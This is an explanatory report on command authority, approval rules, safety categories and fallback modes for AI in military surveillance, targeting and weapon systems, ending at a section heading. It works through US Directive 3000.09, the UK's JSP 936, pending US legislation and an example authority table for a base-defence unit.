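# Command authority and fallback modes for AI in military surveillance, command and weapon systems

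## What these systems do and what command authority and fallback modes mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, merge reports from different sensors, suggest targets, compare plans and steer weapons. Some of these uses belong to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary or an area. Other uses belong to command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook for defence projects that include AI, gives examples ranging from object recognition in ISR to software that drafts courses of action, divides tasks between crewed and uncrewed vehicles and plans supplies.

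Much of this software is used far from any weapon. As of 2026, the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind behind well-known chatbots, had no publicly known role in US autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But if software far from the weapon picks out the wrong vehicle, even a careful crew can end up destroying it. The US military calls this an unintended engagement, which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. A specifier, the person who writes down what such a system must do, therefore has to consider the whole path from sensor to strike.

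### The kill chain

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on Earth. His prediction became an unofficial slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and later versions added "engage" and "assess". Those six words now name the steps of the kill chain, which runs from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes these steps for targets nobody planned for, when the whole sequence may have to be completed within minutes.

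Suppose an enemy has hidden truck-mounted rocket launchers in a farming district, and a surveillance drone is filming the roads. In the *find* step, or detection, image-recognition software scans the video and flags anything shaped like a launcher. Say 10,000 vehicles pass in a day, 20 of them launchers, and the software catches 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It will flag 18 launchers and about 100 farm trucks. Checking 118 vehicles is far easier than checking 10,000, but roughly five flags in six are wrong, so a flagged vehicle is only a candidate for further investigation.

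To *fix* the target is to establish what and where it is, precisely enough to attack it. Data fusion software matches the video of one truck with a radar track and an intercepted radio transmission, and produces a single identity and position. The rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and within what limits a force may fight, partly determine how good the identification has to be.

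To *track* the truck is to keep following it from then on. If the drone loses sight of the truck behind a wood for three minutes, and the truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within three kilometres of where it disappeared, an area of about 28 square kilometres. Software can predict where the truck will reappear and pick the most likely match, but the U.S. Air Force warns that after a break in the track the crew may have to repeat the fix, and possibly the find.

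The *target* step requires most of the judgment. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage, and check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Then they obtain approval to attack. This can be the longest of the six steps, so it is an obvious place to look for time savings. Target-nomination software might rank this launcher above the other seventeen, and planning software might propose which aircraft to send and by what route. Both are decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations but leave the decision to a person.

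In the *engage* step, someone confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand. An AI seeker in the missile may then track the truck and steer for the last few seconds. In the *assess* step, sensors observe the scene again, and software may compare images from before and after the strike. If the assessment wrongly lists a burnt-out truck as intact, the crew may attack it again, and by then rescuers could be standing next to it.

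In real operations, these steps overlap. An armed drone that detects a target itself can go through find and fix almost at once and then shorten the approval too. Even at that speed, the operation must preserve kill-chain integrity, which means that each step receives authentic, current and traceable information and is taken only by a person or system with the authority to take it. Suppose the fix was right at 14:00, but since 14:10 the crew has been following a milk lorry that came out of the wood instead. Every later step could follow procedure and the strike would still hit the lorry.

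### Weapon classes and the loop

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines categories of weapons by what the operator does before and during an attack. The wording may change, since President Trump ordered a rewrite on June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model. The system can still automate tasks such as tracking targets, choosing when to fire and homing in on them.

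Under the US definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

A missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a specific truck-mounted launcher and fires the missile to home in on it. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over the district and attack any launcher that its seeker recognises. It becomes operator-supervised if the operator also has a live picture and a stop command that works in time.

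Public debate tends to use different terms, which describe where the human stands relative to a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to full autonomy.

The match is only rough, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, who can step in if something goes wrong. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The same hardware could apparently support either arrangement. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how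 a force chooses to use it, and borderline cases cause arguments about which rules apply.

Both vocabularies also mainly describe the last part of the kill chain. The U.S. Department of Defense directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A missile that an operator fires at a chosen launcher therefore counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, even if software found the launcher, identified it and put it at the top of the target list. Neither label depends on whether the operator was in a position to choose differently.

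### Command, control and the person at the screen

Command and control are different jobs, though they usually appear as one phrase. Command means setting the purpose and limits of an operation and bearing responsibility for it. Control means directing its execution. In the launcher example, a commander decides that destroying launchers is worth the risk, forbids strikes from landing within 300 metres of the village school, and names the officers who may approve an attack. An operations centre then exercises control by moving the drone, assigning an aircraft and passing on the coordinates.

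Commanders can delegate the authority to engage, and the U.S. Air Force advises giving it to whichever command-and-control (C2) node has the best information about the situation and direct communication with the weapon's operators. Software can similarly take over much of the control. Command is different because someone has to answer for the result, and the UK Ministry of Defence reserves that responsibility for humans, as "unique moral agents".

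Command authority is the lawful power of a designated person to order, limit or stop an action, together with responsibility for it. Putting someone in front of a screen doesn't give them that authority. For example, an officer might have to approve every truck that the software nominates. At 40 nominations an hour, that leaves 90 seconds for each. The officer sees a cropped image, a label and a confidence score, all from the same software, and has nothing to check them against. Refusing requires a written explanation, while approving takes one click. Although a human is in the loop, the software's ranking will determine the outcome in nearly every case.

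The UK Ministry of Defence worries that credible but incorrect output could lead operators into poor decisions. It advises project teams to identify the operator's other sources of information, so that the teams can judge how much influence the AI's advice has. A bill that three members of the US House introduced in July 2026 goes further. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets through a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

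Operators need good information early enough to act on it. Every attack has a commit point, the moment after which nobody can abort it. Suppose a guided bomb takes 40 seconds to fall and can still steer into an empty field until 8 seconds before impact. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice a problem and react, and the abort signal takes 2 seconds to arrive. The operator therefore can't save a school bus that comes into view less than 15 seconds before impact. Even an operator who watches the whole fall can supervise the attack only for the first 25 seconds.

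The person who is able to stop an attack may not be the person with the authority to stop it. For example, a technician may be able to cut the link to a weapon without having any authority to interfere, while the commander who has that authority can't use it because the radio has failed.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Any AI component has an operational design domain, the stated conditions its makers designed and tested it for. For the launcher recogniser, these might be daylight, clear weather and a camera height of 2,000 to 5,000 metres. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its teams not to expect a system to be reliable outside its domain, or free of errors inside it. Bad weather can take a system outside its domain, and an enemy will try to do so deliberately with netting, decoys or jamming.

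A fallback mode is the defined behaviour that a system adopts when it fails or leaves its operational design domain. The obvious choice is to stop. This is usually a good choice for the strike on the launcher, where stopping means that the missile flies into open ground and the launcher gets away. The launcher may fire later, but the crew will probably get another chance to strike it.

Suppose a warship's radar detects several missiles 27 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres a second. The first will hit in 90 seconds. The ship's defensive guns can select and engage missiles without further orders while an officer supervises. Twenty seconds after detection, the software registers a sensor fault and shuts the guns down, much as a factory robot halts after a fault. Restarting them takes a minute. By then the first missile is three kilometres away, ten seconds from impact.

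The factory rule works when the machine is the main hazard, because cutting the power removes the danger. But on the ship, cutting the power leaves the crew undefended against someone else's weapon. Continuing to fire is also hard to justify, because guns with a faulty sensor might shoot down a friendly helicopter. A sensible fallback is probably somewhere in between. For instance, the guns might switch to a second radar and fire only at objects with the speed and height of an incoming missile. The right design will depend on the ship, the threat and what else is in the air.

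UK and U.S. policy both leave room for this. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for careful thought about whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (keep working in some usable form). The U.S. Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean getting risk as low as possible by never engaging targets. The House bill would also exempt missile defence systems, according to Axios.

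People also need a reversionary procedure, which is a way to carry on the task when the AI is unavailable or they don't trust it. For the drone unit, that might mean analysts watching the video themselves and plotting trucks on a map. If the unit has gone from twelve analysts to three since the software arrived, it may have a written procedure but too few people to carry it out.

Sometimes the AI produces a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. One protection against this is a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler component that checks a system as it operates and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. A monitor on the strike system could block any weapon release with an aim point inside the 300-metre circle around the school. It would only have to compare coordinates, not recognise a launcher, so it would be much easier to test than the AI.

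Someone then has to judge whether the whole arrangement is good enough to use. To do this they use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The stated use matters because trials over summer fields might support a strong case for the launcher recogniser in July but provide very little evidence about how the same software performs over snow.

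Whether the system is the drone's recogniser, the missile's seeker or the ship's guns, whoever specifies it has to settle who may decide, on what information, and what happens when something fails.

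## Working out which rules, approvals and safety categories apply

A force that hunts rocket launchers with a drone and a missile might buy three AI products: recognition software for the drone's video, a program that ranks the targets, and a seeker for the missile. Each can fall under different rules, and the rules for the missile depend on how the force intends to use it. It helps to sort this out before design begins, because the rules determine who has to approve the weapon and what evidence the approvers will want.

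For US weapons, the main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. The directive's main practical effect is that some weapons need approval from very senior officials, while others go through the ordinary purchasing process.

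### Five questions for a US weapon

A reviewer first asks whether the product is a weapon system. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or non-lethal, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, and manually guided munitions such as wire-guided missiles. It also excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and anything else that isn't a weapon. The directive therefore covers the missile but not the surveillance drone, and probably not the ranking program.

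The next step is to classify the weapon. Under the directive, an otherwise semi-autonomous missile counts as an autonomous weapon for approval purposes if it has a mode in which it chooses targets itself, even if crews seldom use that mode.

Then the reviewer checks for an exemption. Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use;
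- operator-supervised weapons that protect a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, from attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only to attacks on materiel, which roughly means equipment rather than people. Small changes in use can affect whether a weapon is exempt. A warship's supervised guns fit the second exemption when they fire at incoming missiles. If the navy mounts the same guns on land to protect an unstaffed ammunition depot, they no longer fit, because the exemption for fixed sites covers only installations with personnel. If the guns fire at speedboats with crews aboard, someone will have to decide whether a crewed boat counts as materiel.

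An exempt weapon must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and undergo testing and a legal review. The directive also calls for purchasing staff to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

Fourth, a weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development starts: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

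At the first approval, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second approval, the developers must have demonstrated the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers must also have finished their review, and there must be a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

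Horowitz told reporters that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, so a laboratory can experiment with an autonomous weapon before any senior official reviews it. There is less leeway at the fielding stage, because fielding means any operational use, including a unit taking a prototype to war.

Approval also covers only the weapon that the officials saw. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". If the officials approved a missile that hunts launchers over summer farmland, a later update that adds fuel lorries to its targets would probably need a new review, and a fix for a crash in the logging code probably wouldn't. Retraining the seeker for snow is a less clear case. Since AI developers may want to retrain their software every few weeks, a sensible request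 for approval would describe the range of changes it is meant to cover. The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon System Working Group can advise on whether a particular weapon needs review.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the law of war or the directive's general rules on design and testing.

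Here is how the questions sort some simple cases:

| System | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher-recognition software on an unarmed drone | Outside the directive | No |
| Missile that attacks only a launcher an operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile that circles and attacks any launcher it recognises | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Supervised guns on a crewed ship, firing at incoming missiles | Operator-supervised | No |
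| The same guns at a depot with no staff | Operator-supervised | Yes, twice |
| Jammer that cuts the radio links of enemy drones by itself | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |

### A tank formation that scatters

The line between the second and third rows depends on what the operator selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a formation can break up. In a case that Just Security describes, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may search for them.

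Suppose a commander selects ten tanks, each of which can drive at 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes, a tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If there are five other tanks of the same model in that area, and each drone attacks the first tank it finds, about one attack in three will hit a tank that nobody selected. This will happen even if the recognition software works perfectly, because the software doesn't distinguish the tanks the commander chose from others of the same model.

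The five extra tanks may well be enemy tanks, which the force could lawfully attack. But the commander approved the strike when the formation was on an open road. One of the extra tanks might be parked beside a clinic, and nobody has weighed the danger to the people inside.

There is a reasonable argument for letting the drones continue, since the commander has already judged these tanks worth attacking and tanks under threat can be expected to scatter. If scattering cancels the order, the enemy has an easy defence against every semi-autonomous swarm, especially where jamming stops the drones from contacting their operators. But Just Security says the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. If the drones then broke the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible.

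The directive partly answers this in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. If a missile takes two minutes to arrive, the same tanks could have moved one kilometre, so the circle they could be in covers about three square kilometres. If it takes 20 minutes, the circle is a hundred times as large. It's hard to see how any procedure could keep other tanks out of a circle that size, so a swarm that searches it looks much more like an autonomous weapon.

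To keep the swarm in the semi-autonomous class, a specifier can limit its attacks to the targets the commander chose. For example, the drones might attack only tanks that a sensor has tracked continuously since the commander selected them. If the track breaks, the drones must get new input from the operator or end the attack. The directive's rule on overrunning the intended time or area would require the same. Under these limits, a jammed swarm may return with its weapons unused. A force that won't accept this can still seek approval for the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

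### Weapons that can do more than their crews allow

The maker of the Altius drone has placed its operator both on and in the loop. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets on their own. When connected to Anduril's Lattice software, they can also coordinate with each other in hunter-killer swarms, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision on every attack.

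Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are *intended* to act autonomously. A drone like this is probably exempt if its software refuses to attack without an operator's consent. If the operator can select an autonomous mode from a menu and only the unit's standing orders forbid it, a reviewer could fairly question whether the exemption applies.

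The directive forbids commanders in the field from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways outside the exemptions, unless they first get the senior approvals. But a commander who is losing a battle may be tempted to break this rule, and the rule alone won't stop the drone from operating outside the exemptions. It would be safer to lock the mode in software and have the drone record every change of mode and every approval to attack.

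Such records would also help settle later disputes about how a weapon was used. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. The drone's capabilities can't settle the dispute, which is about how its crew used it.

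### Surveillance and decision software outside the directive

For the recognition software and the ranking program, the US procedure usually ends at the first question. Neither is a weapon, so they don't go to the senior officials, even though together they may determine which truck a missile hits.

Early in the war with Iran in 2026, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strike drew scrutiny to the military's use of AI to identify targets. A review of the missile alone wouldn't have corrected the label, whatever part AI played. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people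 in control when AI identifies and recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but someone would have to decide where the weapon system ends. Maps and weather forecasts also feed into strikes, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review them all. A workable boundary might include software that nominates or ranks individual targets and exclude software that only informs the people who do so.

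The directive may already cover some of this software, because it takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that a ranking program built for one type of missile is part of that missile system. The argument is weaker for a program that serves every unit in a theatre of war. According to Just Security, it is also unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit.

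The law of war and the rules of engagement still govern any attack that relies on software outside the directive. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, also apply. They require, among other things, that people can trace how an AI capability works and can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. But nobody has to sign off on a target-ranking program's compliance with these principles before development or before fielding.

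### The UK's wider net

The UK instead starts by asking whether the project includes AI. The Ministry of Defence's rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), explicitly covers recognition software for ISR and algorithms for C2. It therefore applies to both the launcher recogniser and the ranking program, even if no one ever connects them to a weapon.

JSP 936 applies so broadly that it covers a lot of harmless software, such as programs that forecast demand for spare parts, along with programs that nominate targets. These don't need equal attention, so project teams rate the risk and refer the riskier projects to more senior levels. Much like the US exemptions, the rating determines how senior the decision-maker must be. The rating can reflect what a system might do to people, whereas the US procedure depends first on whether the system is a weapon.

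A US developer can avoid senior review by building something that isn't legally a weapon, and a British team could avoid it by rating its own project too low. The person who checks the British rating therefore needs to be independent of the team. For a recogniser that both countries will use, it makes sense to prepare the British assessment even if the only US paperwork is a note that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply.

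### Safety categories for software

Directive 3000.09 also requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E (MIL-STD-882E), the 2012 revision of the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Whether or not a system is labelled a "weapon", the standard sorts its software into five control categories, according to how much influence the software has over something dangerous and how likely its mistakes are to be caught.

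| Category | What the software does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect an error and step in safely | A seeker steering a missile after the commit point |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident | Ship's guns with a separate cut-off |
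| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or provides information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | A target recogniser whose results analysts check against a second sensor |
| 4. Influential | Provides safety-related information that an operator uses, but needn't act on to avoid an accident | A display of routine maintenance warnings |
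| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety-significant information | A program that schedules leave |

"Autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" mean different things in the safety standard and in Directive 3000.09. For example, a missile that an operator fires at a chosen truck is semi-autonomous under the directive, but its steering software may be autonomous under the standard during the last eight seconds of flight, when nobody can call it off.

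The standard then sets the required safety work according to the category and the worst harm the software could contribute to. If that harm is a death, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of software in categories 1 and 2, and then carry out in-depth safety tests. For category 3 they may leave out the analysis of the code, and for category 4 the analysis of the design as well. A developer can therefore save work by getting the software into a higher-numbered category.

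Software that informs critical decisions belongs in category 3 or above. This includes an advisory program that sends an officer 40 target nominations an hour, because whether to attack a truck is a critical decision. Its developer may well propose category 4, on the grounds that the program only informs and the officer decides, but informing a critical decision is enough to rule that category out. Category 3 also assumes several independent safeguards, and this officer has none, because everything on the screen comes from the program itself.

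The project team could add safeguards, such as a second sensor and enough time for the officer to consult it. Without these, it would be prudent to treat the program as category 2, even though it controls no hardware. The same code can therefore belong in a different category at a different headquarters.

A further difficulty is that the standard deals with mishaps, which it defines as events that cause *unintentional* death, injury or damage. A bomb that falls off an aircraft on the runway is clearly a mishap. An attack on a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a launcher is harder to classify, because the crew meant to attack but didn't mean to hit a lorry. If the team doesn't count this as a mishap, it could conclude that the ranking program has no safety impact, since the program can't set off a bomb by accident. The hazard list should state that unintended engagements count as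 mishaps.

### The rewrite and the Senate bill

The US rules are due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days of June 5 and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but as of early December no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the one to work from. Anyone who classifies a weapon now should record which version they used and expect to classify the weapon again under the new one.

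The memorandum gives little detail about what the new directive should contain. It requires the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately and without bypassing the chain of command, and the directive must fit a general policy of faster adoption, reliable and controllable systems, and accountable commanders. Separate clauses limit suppliers' power to disable or alter AI that forces depend on, which affects who can switch a system off.

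Congress may put some of the rules into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. As Arms Control Today reported, the draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and would require that covered systems:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or terminate their operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
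- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

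According to NOTUS, the draft would stop the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it could reach beyond weapons to some of the planning software that Directive 3000.09 misses. But it doesn't spell out what that judgment involves. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that another phrase in the draft, "ultimate human responsibility", comes from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. That phrase also needs spelling out, because an officer can be fully responsible for a strike that they had 90 seconds to consider.

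The requirement for manual control could also cause problems for missile defence, where an attack may be over before a person can take over the guns. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

None of this is binding yet. On December 8 the House and the Senate each released a version of the bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. Specifiers will need to check whether the enacted bill includes the committee's requirements. The record-keeping and termination requirements are worth designing for now, since they are useful even if they don't become law and expensive to add later.

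### Speed against scrutiny

To justify moving faster, the White House argues that earlier administrations held AI back with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors pursued their own autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. It adds that AI can protect troops and make attacks more precise, which would reduce harm to civilians. If that's right, slow approvals also put troops and civilians at risk. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months.

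Delay seems hardest to justify in defence against drones. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued new guidance to speed up buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A corrected version of the guidance followed in November.

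Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will change its policy before thinking through the consequences. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions in the kill chain makes it easier to kill people, and therefore easier to go to war. He had written to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering in the rewrite, and hadn't yet heard back.

A defence official replied through NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 text doesn't support that claim, because it requires appropriate human judgment and sets out how a weapon that selects and engages targets without an operator can be approved. So Gallego's worry about humans being removed from the decision applies to the existing directive as well as to any new one.

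The need for speed is also a limited reason to change the senior review, because a supervised gun that protects a staffed base from drones is already exempt and urgent cases can get a waiver. If such guns take too long to reach the troops, the delay probably comes from ordinary purchasing, testing or budgets. Fixing those delays wouldn't require changing the review of weapons that go out and look for targets, where Gallego's objections are strongest.

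Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, worries less about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force. An annual review strengthens that argument, since a new Secretary of Defense can remove what a predecessor put in a directive.

### International talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, since 2013. Disagreement over how to define an autonomous weapon has been one obstacle, according to Just Security. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous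 weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

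A system could satisfy Bessent's wording and still give the officer at the screen very little control. For now, someone writing a specification can't test a design against either statement. The Geneva experts have until late 2028 to produce something more precise. If the Pentagon keeps to the White House's timetable, it will have reviewed Directive 3000.09 twice by then.

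## Assigning the authority to use force, to abort and to switch the system off

Whoever writes the system's specification can use an authority table to set out who in a particular unit may order an attack with the weapon, who may call the attack off, and who may switch off the software. Senior approval to field the weapon doesn't settle these points. The table has a row for each act and columns for the person who may perform it, the conditions, the delegation allowed and the time at which the authority expires.

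### A table for a base-defence unit

Suppose a unit uses small interceptors to defend an air base, where 600 people work, against attack drones. Software picks out possible drones from radar and camera data. Normally it proposes one target at a time, and a duty officer approves each attack.

A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers the last six kilometres in 120 seconds. If an interceptor takes 45 seconds to reach it, the duty officer has 75 seconds for approvals, which is enough for five at 15 seconds each. If eight drones arrive together, three will get through. The system therefore has a second mode, called raid mode. In this mode it attacks anything in the defended zone with the size, speed and height of an attack drone, while the duty officer watches and can stop it. Under the US rules, raid mode would probably fit the exemption for supervised weapons that defend a staffed base.

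| Act | Who may do it | Conditions | Delegation | Authority expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate a target | Recognition software or any sensor operator | Object is inside radar coverage | Open to everyone on watch | When the track breaks |
| Validate it | Identification sergeant | Radar and camera agree, and no friendly or civilian flight matches | To a second trained analyst, never to software | After 30 seconds, or when the track breaks |
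| Authorise attack | Duty officer | Single target: validated and inside the zone. Raid mode: sergeant confirms six or more drones | To the deputy on the watch list, who can't pass it on | Single target: after one attack. Raid mode: after 10 minutes unless the base commander renews it, or 2 minutes after the last hostile track |
| Change the search area | Base commander | Air traffic control confirms that the new area is clear | To the duty officer, only to shrink the area | At the end of the watch |
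| Abort | Duty officer, interceptor operator or air traffic controller | Any doubt about the target | None needed | At the commit point |
| Disable the AI | Duty officer | Software breaks its limits, or its results look wrong | To the technician on watch, if the duty officer doesn't answer | When the commander restores the AI |
| Restore it | Base commander | Technician has found the fault and the system passes a check | To the deputy commander, never to the person who disabled it | After one restart |

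The person applying the conditions has to be able to check them from their station. "When appropriate" is too vague, because two officers can read it differently and neither can be shown to be wrong. The table lists only posts, so the unit also needs a watch list that names the person in each post for every hour of the day.

Raid mode needs both a time limit and an event that ends it early. Suppose a raid lasts three minutes and an unannounced medical helicopter arrives in the eighth minute. With only the ten-minute limit, raid mode would still be on. Because it also ends two minutes after the last hostile track, it would already have switched off in the fifth minute.

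Three people may abort an attack, but normally only one may disable the AI, because disabling it at the wrong time can do far more harm. A needless abort wastes an interceptor and may let one drone through, while switching off the software during a raid exposes 600 people. If the three disagree about whether to abort, the attack should be aborted, and the unit should put that rule in writing too.

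Under the strict rule on restoring the AI, if the duty officer disables the software by mistake during a raid, the crew must aim by hand until the commander or deputy answers. A good way to find such problems is to go through the table with one person missing each time. If the duty officer is wounded and the deputy is asleep in another building, the base has nobody who can authorise an attack.

### Contexts, modes and gaps

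A table like this helps a project meet several requirements of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, though the Ministry doesn't prescribe one. For every agreed context of use, a project must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, the project must re-examine how people exert control and check that the lines of responsibility are still clear.

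Suppose the unit moves from the air base to a fishing port. The port has no air traffic controller, so only two of the three people who could abort an attack remain, and nobody can confirm that a new search area is clear. The port may also have hobby drones, which look much like small attack drones on radar. At least three rows of the table would need revising, even though the hardware and software are the same.

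A reorganisation can have a similar effect. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027, although Congress must authorise a new unified command. Any unit moved under it will have to check who now holds each authority.

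JSP 936 also requires an analysis of how people and AI divide the work in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that there is no "accountability gap", meaning that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Gaps can easily arise when the system changes modes. If the base's software switched itself to raid mode whenever it counted six drones, it could attack a seventh object without anyone having chosen the mode or decided to attack that object. In the table, the duty officer has to turn raid mode on, so someone is accountable for the decision.

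The duty officer shouldn't answer for everything, though. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour, and it wants named people to be responsible for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data. If the software attacks an air ambulance because its training data contained no helicopters, the person who approved the data shares responsibility. The unit's table should therefore come with a second list of the people responsible for the data, the detection thresholds and the updates.

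### Judgment or control

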